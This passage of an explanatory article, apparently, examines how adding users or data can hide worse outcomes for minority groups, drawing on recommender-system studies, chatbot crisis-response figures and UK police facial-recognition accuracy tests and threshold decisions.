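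The following invented figures show how the balance might come out for 1,000 questions, of which 800 concern Austria and 200 concern Switzerland.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian questions, before | 680 | 40 | 80 |
| Austrian questions, after | 624 | 112 | 64 |
| Swiss questions, before | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Swiss questions, after | 160 | 24 | 16 |
| All questions, before | 680 | 60 | 260 |
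| All questions, after | 784 | 136 | 80 |

The chatbot gives 104 more right answers, which raises its accuracy from 68% to 78%. It also gives more than twice as many wrong answers as before, because it used to decline most of the questions it could not answer. If a wrong legal answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, the addition makes the service worse overall.

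The mix of questions can also reverse the result. In this example, the share of correct answers falls by seven percentage points for Austrian questions and rises by 80 for Swiss ones. If fewer than about 8% of the questions were about Switzerland, the total number of correct answers would fall.

The operator could avoid much of the loss by labelling each document with its country and searching only those for the relevant country. Austrian questions would then have the same distractors as before. But the chatbot would need the country for each question, and would have to ask when a tenant has not given it.

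Whether an addition to the corpus helps therefore depends less on its size than on whether it contains answers or distractors for the questions the operator cares about. For example, one outdated copy of the Austrian tenancy act could do more damage to the answers a tenant in Vienna receives than adding the whole of Swiss tax law.

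## Do average gains hide losses for smaller groups of users? Recommenders and chatbots

Recommenders often use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. Operators usually judge these systems by average accuracy, so they can miss losses in accuracy for smaller groups when new users join.

### How newcomers change other people's recommendations

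The simplest form of collaborative filtering counts what the viewers of one title also watched. Suppose a film service operates only in Finland, and 100 of its users have watched a crime series. Sixty of them also watched a Finnish drama and 30 watched an American thriller, so the service recommends the drama to anyone who finishes the series. The service then opens in a larger country, where 400 people watch the series, and 40 of them also watch the drama and 280 the thriller. The combined counts are 100 for the drama and 310 for the thriller, so the service now recommends the thriller to everyone who finishes the series, including Finnish viewers.

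If these shares also describe what later viewers will enjoy, the recommendation used to suit 60% of Finnish viewers and now suits 30% of them and 70% of the newcomers. The average over all 500 viewers is 62%, two points higher than before the expansion, although the success rate in Finland has halved.

The service could avoid this by using more of each viewer's history. Suppose 50 of the Finnish viewers and ten of the newcomers had also watched a Finnish comedy, and 38 of these 60 people watched the drama and 18 the thriller. For anyone who has seen both the series and the comedy, the drama is again the better recommendation. So the harm depends on whether the model can distinguish the groups.

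Larger services often use matrix factorisation, which summarises a huge table of users and items with a limited number of taste patterns. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) shows mathematically that such a model can lose a minority's taste completely. The model keeps the patterns with the largest singular values, which measure how much of the table each pattern explains. For a group whose members all like the same items, the singular value is the square root of the product of the number of users in the group and the number of items they like.

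For example, 100 people who like the same ten Finnish films form a pattern with a singular value of about 32, and 80 people who like ten other films form one of about 28. A model with room for one pattern keeps the Finnish one. If the second group grows to 400, its singular value rises to about 63 and the model drops the Finnish pattern, although the people who like Finnish films have not changed. Real models have room for dozens of patterns, but their users may have far more tastes than that.

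Fedorova and colleagues also tested how one group's behaviour affects another's recommendations, using reading histories from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model to suggest young-adult books, and it mostly suggested popular titles to readers who preferred niche ones. They then edited the training data so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books had also read niche authors. Suggestions for the readers of those authors improved significantly, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only the average would have missed a large change for a small group. The experiment simulated a campaign by existing users, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of user growth.

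### Totals can rise while the model stays the same

Even when new users do not affect anyone else's results, they change the number of people harmed. Suppose an AI service makes a harmful error each month for 2% of users in a large group and 10% in a small one. In the table, these rates stay fixed, and only the total number of users and the share in each group change.

| Users | Small group's share | Harmed in large group | Harmed in small group | Total harmed | Average rate |
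|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 19,000 | 5,000 | 24,000 | 2.4% |
| 10 million | 5% | 190,000 | 50,000 | 240,000 | 2.4% |
| 10 million | 20% | 160,000 | 200,000 | 360,000 | 3.6% |
| 10 million | 1% | 198,000 | 10,000 | 208,000 | 2.1% |

If the number of users grows tenfold and the mix stays the same, ten times as many people are harmed. If the small group's share rises to 20% with the same growth, 15 times as many people are harmed, and the small group makes up more than half of them, up from about a fifth. In the last row, the average improves even though neither group gets better service and almost nine times as many people are harmed as at the start.

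The average error rate can also rise while the service improves for everyone. If an update cut the error rate to 1.8% for the majority and 9% for the minority, the service with ten million users and a 20% minority would still average 3.2%, above the original 2.4%.

### Which users get worse recommendations

In 2018 Ekstrand and colleagues compared recommendation accuracy by age and sex in two public datasets, Last.fm music listening and MovieLens film ratings. They found differences between men and women in both. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson repeated the study with a standard matrix factorisation model in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021). They hid a fifth of each test user's items and checked how highly the model ranked them.

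Recommendations were less accurate for women than for men, though the difference was significant on only some measures. Accuracy also fell steadily with age, though in the Last.fm data this trend appeared only when the researchers used age groups of equal size. Last.fm users from countries with many users in the data got better recommendations than those from countries with few. Grouping the countries by GDP per person did not produce the same trend.

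The best predictor of accuracy, however, was how much a person had used the service. Among Last.fm users aged 34 or over, 24% were in the lowest of seven usage bands, compared with 11% of those aged 18 or under. Women were also slightly more likely than men to be light users. Part of the gap between groups may therefore come from short histories, which new users cannot avoid. But Neophytou and colleagues point out that poor recommendations may also lead people to use the service less.

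Another likely cause is popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' tastes justify. In the MovieLens data, accuracy was higher for people who watched popular films. In the Last.fm data, it was high for people with either mainstream or very unusual tastes, perhaps because the model could recommend artists they already played.

Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated how such a bias might develop as people follow recommendations, starting with about 12,000 Last.fm users. In each of 100 rounds, every simulated user played one recommended track, and the researchers retrained the model on the longer histories. By the end, the share of local music in recommendations from NeuMF, a neural model, was about 40% lower than in users' original listening, and the share of American music was 17% higher.

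ItemKNN, an older method that recommends tracks that share many listeners with those a user has already played, kept the average share of local music almost unchanged. But its recommendations departed from the mix of countries in individual users' histories more than those of any other personalised model in the test. It must have shifted some users towards local music and others away from it, and these shifts nearly cancelled out in the average.

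A country's size did not reliably predict the effect. Users in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy saw some of the largest shifts. Norway, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia had few users in the data, but those users saw smaller shifts, possibly because they already played a lot of American music. Having different tastes from the majority may therefore matter more than belonging to a small group. The simulation probably exaggerates the shifts, because real listeners can ignore recommendations.

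Reporting accuracy by group can also hide losses. According to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), recommenders that are fair between groups can still be very unfair to individual users, even with as many as one group for every 20 users.

### What small groups gain from more users

Someone with an unusual taste may share it with few people nearby but thousands abroad, as Netflix argued in 2016 when it launched in 130 more countries. Netflix had previously grouped countries into regions and trained a separate model for each region. According to its *Recommending for the World* (2016), data from a large country dominated the model for its region and made it worse at learning the tastes of smaller countries. But a separate model for each small country would have had too little data.

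Netflix trained a single model for the whole world and tried to make it account for language, location and where each title was popular. *A Global Approach to Recommendations* describes a community of members who liked a particular kind of anime. Japan had more of them than any other country, but over 90% lived elsewhere. A fan in Japan could therefore benefit from the choices of at least nine fans abroad for every one at home, and a fan in a country with few such members would gain even more.

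Pooling data from many countries can also create false patterns. Suppose *The Matrix* is available only in France and *Equilibrium* only in the United States. Nobody can watch both, so a simple model would wrongly predict that they appeal to different people, even if the same people would enjoy both. Netflix therefore had to give its algorithms data on which titles each member could have watched.

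Netflix published no accuracy figures by country, so its claims of improvement are hard to check. The company acknowledged that worldwide measures could miss a fault until it affected many members, and that measures for small groups were noisy. A spokesperson later told Quartz that where people live, their sex and their age are "not significantly indicative" of what they will enjoy. Even if that is true, recommendations can be more accurate for some groups than others, as they were in the Last.fm and MovieLens data.

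More data usually raises average accuracy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (Abdou, 2026) tested ten combinations of software and algorithm on 11 large datasets, training them on samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions such as ratings or plays. In about three-quarters of the cases, accuracy was highest with the largest sample. But Abdou drew the samples so that each user's share of the data stayed roughly the same. Larger samples therefore gave many of the same people longer histories, which is different from adding new users. Abdou also did not report results by group.

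Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, came closer to testing the effect of adding users. For each of three datasets (location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews), they trained a model on a random fifth of the users. They then added other users and retrained the model, but measured accuracy only for the original users. Any change in accuracy therefore came from the added users' effect on the original users' recommendations.

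They divided the newcomers into four types according to whether they were heavy or light users and whether they preferred popular or niche items. Adding heavy users with niche tastes raised average accuracy the most in all three datasets. It also improved recommendations for the original niche users by up to 10%. Adding light users with mainstream tastes often helped least. In the business review dataset, newcomers of any type barely improved average accuracy.

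Heavy users are valuable partly because they bring more data per person. But heavy mainstream users had almost as many interactions each and helped less, so what a user's history contains must also matter. These results weaken the claim that newcomers generally help one group at another's expense. They are still averages over all users or all niche users, so a Finnish viewer in the earlier example could lose even if niche users as a whole gained.

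Studies of online shops also found uneven gains from pooling data across countries. *Cross-Market Product Recommendation* (2021) used German data to improve recommendations for Canadian shoppers, split into five groups by the length of their histories. Two methods improved accuracy almost uniformly across the groups, while a third helped only shoppers with short histories. In *Market-Aware Models for Efficient Cross-Market Recommendation* (2023), data from other countries consistently helped two of the larger markets, Canada and Germany, but not the United Kingdom. In *Data Optimisation for a Deep Learning Recommender System* (2021), a model trained on data from a similar market beat one trained on data from a dissimilar market in two of three tests and did slightly worse in the third.

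Pooling can also change which items users see. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on users from all countries with models trained on users from one country. In the Last.fm data, the pooled version of NeuMF recommended less local music to Germans than they normally played, while the version trained only on Germans recommended more. ItemKNN showed the opposite effect in Brazil, where the pooled version favoured local music and the version trained only on Brazilians did not.

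The researchers then repeated the test with 30,000 users of the streaming service Deezer. With the same country labels and ten recommendations per user, the pooled models now favoured local music in France, Germany and Brazil. Using other country labels reversed some of these results, and no set of labels covered more than 80% of the plays. Pooling clearly affects how much local music is recommended, but these data do not support a general rule about whether the amount rises or falls.

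An operator can also change how much each group influences the model. Liu and colleagues gave more weight to niche items and adjusted the weight of heavy users. With matrix factorisation, this raised accuracy by 20% on average and by 23% for niche users. With a stronger model, the average gain was only about 1%. Ekstrand and colleagues resampled the training data to change the proportions of user groups, according to *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026). Other researchers added fake users to help those whom the model served badly. *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System* (2026) notes that this made recommendations worse for users the model had served well.

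### When badly served users leave

All of these comparisons assume that users stay. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when badly served people leave and the company retrains its model on those who remain. For each group k, the expected number of users in the next round is

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

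Here λₖ(t) is the number of users in group k in round t, and Rₖ(t) is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the model serves it. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of new arrivals. The company trains each new model to minimise the average loss over all its users, so a larger group has more influence on the model.

In one example, a model must choose a single number for two groups. The ideal number is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group's users stays. When the groups are the same size, the best choice is 0, and about 37% of each group stays. If each group also gains 1,000 new users per round, both remain at about 1,582 users.

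Now suppose that by chance A has 1,700 users and B has 1,500. The best choice moves to 0.0625, so 42% of A but only 32% of B stays. The next round has 1,706 users from A and 1,485 from B. The gap grows from 200 to 221 and at first keeps growing by about 10% a round. Eventually the model serves only A, which grows without limit, while B shrinks to about 1,019 users, nearly all of them newcomers who will leave after one round.

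A successful advertising campaign aimed at A could start the same process, even if B lost no users. The spiral requires a conflict between the groups, so it would not start if the model could give each group its own number. It also would not start if few people left when the service got worse. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an equal balance becomes unstable when a small change in the mix affects the groups' losses strongly enough, relative to how readily people leave.

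Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, requires the company to know only a lower limit for the smallest group's share of users, not who belongs to which group. The company then trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable weighting of users that this limit allows. In practice, the method ignores losses below a cut-off and squares the excess above it. With a cut-off of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 count as 0, 0.04 and 1, so training concentrates on the users the model serves worst.

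Hashimoto and colleagues tested this with autocomplete software. They trained it on tweets in African-American English and standard American English, in various proportions, and asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets with it. For the minority dialect, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect. Each worker took part only once and the researchers simulated the later rounds, so they did not observe a real group shrinking.

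The method may also protect the wrong people. Hu, Niu and colleagues found in 2018 that, for classification errors, the worst case may consist of all the misclassified examples, whichever group they come from. The guarantee for the minority still holds, but it can be too loose to be useful. The method can also give extra weight to mislabelled or malicious data, which can look like a badly served minority. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups it protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination.

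### Rare harms among very many chatbot users

A chatbot's users are part of its reference population only if the company trains the model on their conversations. Otherwise, a new user does not change the answers other people get. But the number of people harmed still grows with the number of users, and a very large service has many users in rare situations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of users who showed signs of three kinds of mental distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

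| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one category, so adding the numbers would count them more than once. The figures also describe the users' condition, not the chatbot's errors. Many of these people may have received a good response, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened their distress.

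The shares are hard to measure because the conversations are rare. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 1.1 million people a week and wrongly flag about 8 million. Without a correction for these false alarms, the estimated share would be 1.1% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI illustrates the same point with a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

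OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the estimate is correct and the share of such conversations stays the same, the weekly number of unsatisfactory responses will return to its old level once ChatGPT has about 2.9 times as many users.

OpenAI did not publish the rate of unsatisfactory responses in ordinary use. In its tests, the updated model responded as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The company chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so multiplying 1.2 million people by the 9% failure rate would not give a valid estimate of the harm.

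OpenAI's post also gives no breakdown by language or region, though response quality could easily differ between them. One of its sample answers refers people in the United States to the crisis line 988, but someone elsewhere needs a local number. Suppose half of the 1.2 million people write in English and get a bad response 1% of the time, while the other half write in other languages and get one 3% of the time. There would be 6,000 bad responses a week in English and 18,000 in other languages, and the overall rate of 2% would hide the gap. If most new users wrote in other languages, the overall rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

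Such a gap would be hard to detect in a small language. If 0.1% of users wrote in it, about 1,200 of them would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and a 1% failure rate would mean about 12 bad responses. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so their disagreements could easily outnumber the failures.

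## Does a threshold contain the errors in practice? The UK police database

British police can take a face from a CCTV still, a phone video or a social media post and search for it among about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. The photographs are in the Police National Database, where forces run about 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. Police chiefs can set a threshold for these searches. In 2024 they raised it to reduce bias, then reversed the decision a month later.

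### What the laboratory measured

NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the version the police use. It recruited 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Staff photographed each of them in the style of a custody portrait, with a smartphone and with an ordinary camera, and the volunteers also took selfies. The gallery combined a custody-style portrait of each volunteer with about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. NPL then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own portrait in the gallery (mated searches) and 3,914 without it (non-mated searches).

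Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. The table shows the results with thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9.

| Threshold | Mated searches that returned the right person (TPIR) | Non-mated searches that returned somebody (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

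At a threshold of 0.8, the system finds most of the people it misses at 0.9, but 2.7% of non-mated searches return a stranger. At 0.7, it finds less than one more enrolled person in a hundred, while the FPIR rises twelvefold. With photographs as good as these, police would have little reason to go below 0.8.

Police often have worse images than the ones NPL used in its test. The eyes in the test images were about 200 pixels apart, and NPL rejected smartphone photographs that were out of focus. NPL warns that scores can change with image quality and that police may have to adjust the threshold to account for this.

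### Which groups the errors involved

The overall rates hide large differences between groups. The table gives the FPIR at a threshold of 0.8 and the TPIR at 0.9, the threshold at which there were no false positives.

| Group | FPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
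| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The FPIR for white volunteers overall was 0.04% at a threshold of 0.8. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

The higher threshold removed the differences in false positives but created differences in missed matches. Black men had hardly any false positives at a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.9 the software missed 17% of them, compared with 1% of Asian men. If police are looking for a suspect, a missed match mainly harms the victim of the crime, whereas a false match can send officers to an innocent person's home.

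The rates for single groups are rough. The 9.9% comes from searches for only 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The rate for white volunteers is so low that it may come from a single false positive. The gap between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance, but their exact ratio is unreliable.

False matches in such searches affect the people enrolled, so NPL also counted whose photographs ranked first in non-mated searches at a threshold of 0.7. When it gave each group equal weight among the probes, 34% of searches returned a candidate, and 37% of the top candidates were Black women. It then reweighted the probes to match arrests in England and Wales, where most people arrested are white men. This reduced the share of searches that returned a candidate to 13%, and the share of top candidates who were Black women to 9%. In 1,000 searches, the number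 of Black women wrongly ranked first would fall from about 126 to 12, with the same algorithm and gallery. NPL concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

The algorithm's bias still matters. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests in those figures but 9% of the false top candidates, and Asian men for 7% of the arrests but 27% of the false top candidates. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top candidates. Part of the discrepancy comes from the balanced gallery, which holds as many Black women as white men. Without a threshold, when every search returns somebody, Black women made up 4% of the top candidates. The threshold of 0.7 more than doubled their share because it removed weak candidates from other groups more often.

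Tests of an algorithm don't cover how police choose whom to search for. South Wales Police let officers photograph a person with a phone and search for the face on the spot. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom officers chose to scan this way in 2025, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which relays figures from the Guardian. The force scanned only 271 people, so a national figure could be quite different.

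### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

The police database is about 105 times as large as NPL's test gallery. If the software compares the probe with each entry separately, the binomial formula gives an FPIR of about 94% at a threshold of 0.8, up from 2.7% in the test, and about 19% at 0.85, up from 0.2%. These are probably overestimates, because false matches tend to cluster in a few probes. Each volunteer supplied about ten probes, so one easily confused face could have caused several of the false positives.

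Even the result at 0.9 doesn't rule out false positives in use. If NPL's searches were independent, finding none in 3,914 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. In a gallery 105 times larger, that rate would be about 8%. The uncertainty is greater than this because the searches came from only 401 people.

The demographic mix differs as well. If the police database had the same composition as the arrest figures, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test gallery, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. By the grouped formula, the FPIR would rise far more steeply for white men than for Black women, and the gap between them could narrow or reverse. The test can't show which, because the FPIR for white men at 0.8 was zero, and scaling up zero gives no useful estimate.

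The test shows that this version of the software confuses members of some groups with each other much more readily than members of other groups, whatever photographs the gallery holds. The TPIR at a given threshold should also carry over to the police database, if the software scores each pair separately, the candidate list is long enough and the probes are as good as those in the test. But neither the FPIR nor its ratio between groups carries over to a gallery of 19 million photographs, so a threshold that prevented false positives in the laboratory may not prevent them in the police database.

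### The threshold that police reversed

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published NPL's report. According to documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The documents describe the search at the higher threshold as "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

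Whether police had lost real leads depends on how many of the missing results were correct. If the higher threshold found 92% of enrolled people, as 0.9 did in the laboratory, and returned nobody else, then about 15% of the searches were for people in the database. At the lower threshold, those searches could account for only about 15 of the 56 percentage points. The other 41, nearly three-quarters of the results, would come from searches for people who were not in the database, so police would have lost very few real leads with the higher threshold.

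But if the probes were poor, many true matches would have scored low, as they did in the experiments with blurred and shrunken mugshots. In the extreme case, every result at the lower threshold was correct, and the higher threshold lost three-quarters of them. The two percentages are consistent with either account. To decide between them, police would have to check how many people in a sample of the candidates returned only at the lower threshold are the right person.

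Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold the police use. The Home Office says the operational setting returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. NPL found a rate that high at thresholds up to about 0.8, but not at 0.85 or 0.9. The police therefore probably use a setting at which NPL found an FPIR of at least 2.7% and large differences between groups.

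More recent figures show even more searches returning candidates. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 216,000 searches with candidates to review. Most of these candidates probably don't lead to a positive match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, about 2%. Those searches also covered a database of child abuse images, so the rate may not apply to other forces.

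Police still have a reasonable argument for a low threshold. Their search is meant to produce leads. Checking five wrong candidates takes a detective some time, but a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. Home Office tests in 2022 also showed that an upgrade the year before had increased correct matches sevenfold. But the argument depends on reviewers rejecting nearly all of the wrong candidates.

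### What happened after the match

The Home Office relies on two reviews. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer examines the match and looks for other evidence. The results count as intelligence, not evidence. After NPL's findings, police reissued the training and guidance, and the Home Office asked for an inspection.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, also knew of no individual case of harm. According to DIGIT, they attributed this to luck rather than design.

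Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that Choudhury had never been there and spent ten hours in a cell. Thames Valley Police later acknowledged that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force also said that officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest, but they did not catch the error.

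In another case, South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man its officers had wrongly arrested for stalking. He had ranked 32nd in a list of suggested matches. In NPL's test, the right person ranked first or second in all but one of the searches for someone in the database, so with good photographs a candidate ranked that low is almost certainly a stranger. A poor search photograph can push the right person down the list, but more strangers then rank above them. Wilding reports that solicitors are working on further claims.

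Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of an inspection report that His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary published in November 2026. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a result was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Others knew but did not always check enough. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred images and images with several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, replied that the police were committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately.

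The inspectors' findings are not an error rate, but there are so many searches that even rare failures matter. If one in 10,000 of the searches that returned a candidate led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about 20 wrongful arrests a year.

That number can grow even if the threshold holds the FPIR steady. Wilding found that police ran 3,360 searches of the database in 2014, when it held about 12 million custody images. They now run about 300,000 searches a year on 19 million images. The database has grown by more than half and the number of searches nearly ninetyfold, so the software makes about 140 times as many comparisons a year.

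The database contains some images that police should not have kept. Choudhury's custody photograph was taken in 2021, when police mistook him for a suspect after someone had attacked him. They released him without charge but kept the picture. According to Computer Weekly, estimates of how many images are held unlawfully range from hundreds of thousands to several million. If there were three million, deleting them would reduce false matches by roughly a sixth at the same threshold, without losing any match that police were entitled to make.

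The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was unaware of the bias until shortly before the Home Office published the test. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO had begun auditing forces that adopted the technology early, and by August 2026 it had audited five and found their compliance inconsistent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Compliance was worse for searches of stored images than for live cameras. The audits examined how forces handle personal data, so a good result would not have shown that the matches were accurate.

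### The replacement algorithm

In its defence, Cognitec says the police are using old software. It told Biometric Update that several upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia instead.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the algorithm with the same volunteers and custody photographs. The right person came first in all 3,513 mated searches (searches for someone enrolled in the database). At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found every enrolled person and returned no strangers, so there were no differences between groups.

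Differences appeared outside that range, though they were smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold of 2,010, where the overall FPIR was 5%, the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. Differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

The range could be much narrower in the full database. Its lower end, where false positives stopped, should rise with the highest wrong score. The FPIR fell from 5% at a threshold of 2,010 to zero at 3,052. If it kept falling at about the same pace, a gallery 105 times larger would raise the lower end by roughly 900 points, almost to the top of the range. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and it may be too pessimistic for Idemia, because NIST found in 2019 that the FPIR of one of the company's algorithms was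 stable.

Poor probe images, such as blurred CCTV stills, could also narrow the range by lowering its upper end, which is the threshold at which the search first missed an enrolled person. A trial on the real database with real probes could show whether any threshold still separates the scores of correct matches from those of false ones.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the Home Office will base the recommended settings on NPL's evidence and other sources, and will monitor accuracy and fairness in use. It leaves later changes to the police as operational policy, so they could lower the threshold again if forces complained of too few leads, as they did before. They would have less reason to do so with a better algorithm, because the stricter setting loses fewer true matches.

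In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement to be operating during 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November alongside plans for a new law, says forces will be able to adopt the replacement "from next year".

### Live cameras and small watchlists

Live facial recognition uses much smaller galleries. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. The volunteers walked through crowds in London and Cardiff in front of police cameras, and the laboratory later replayed the video against test watchlists. At the default threshold of 0.6, the results were:

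| Watchlist | TPIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | 89% | 1 in 60,000 |
| 10,000 images | 89% | 1 in 6,000 |

The exact tenfold difference in FPIR probably comes from applying the N × FMR rule, so it is not strong evidence for the rule. Mansfield used a set of about 178,000 photographs and explains that the laboratory scaled the results to the size and composition of real watchlists to assess fairness in operational use. The figures are therefore better read as estimates than as two separate measurements.

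They also depend on very few people. Against the full set of photographs, only seven volunteers had a false positive at 0.6, one at 0.62 and none at 0.64. False positives were more common at 0.58 and 0.56, where they affected significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones. Mansfield therefore recommends a threshold of at least 0.6. The Metropolitan Police cited the study as evidence that its technology was free of bias, but Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the force's live recognition, objected that there was too little data for that conclusion. With only seven people affected at 0.6, a difference between groups would have had to be very large to be statistically significant.

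The study is better evidence that the software had improved. An earlier version found 72% of people on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000, with an FPIR of about 0.1%. The newer version found more of the people on the list, and its FPIR, scaled to 3,000 images, would be about 0.005%, one-twentieth of the earlier version's. That improvement would let a force use a watchlist twenty times as long without increasing the number of false alerts per passer-by.

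Police report fewer false alerts than these rates predict. In a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces and counted one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. At Mansfield's rates, that many scans would produce about 80 false alerts with a watchlist of 10,000, or eight with 1,000. The difference could come from a threshold above 0.6 or from the uncertainty in an estimate based on seven people. Officers may also have mistaken some false alerts for correct ones. Statewatch notes that the force had not released its full evaluation.

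Face scans, like database searches, are increasing. Police scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024, according to Wilding. The Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts in three million faces in 2024–25. At that rate, 8.6 million scans a year would produce about 29 false alerts. One earlier alert led officers to stop Shaun Thompson, a Black anti-knife-crime campaigner, and question him for more than 20 minutes. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

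The tests of the NEC, Cognitec and Idemia algorithms used the same 401 volunteers. NPL also used their images to test a live algorithm from Corsight, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. Reusing the volunteers makes the products easier to compare, but it does not enlarge the sample. If 60 Black women are too few to give a precise error rate for one algorithm, they are also too few for the other three.

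Counts from the street also leave out missed matches, because officers do not know which wanted people walked past without an alert. Mansfield could measure missed matches only by sending known people through the crowd, and the system missed 11% of them. A force that raised its threshold after a false alert would see fewer false alerts, but it would need another such test to find out how many more wanted people it was missing.

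## Do human checks catch the extra false matches?

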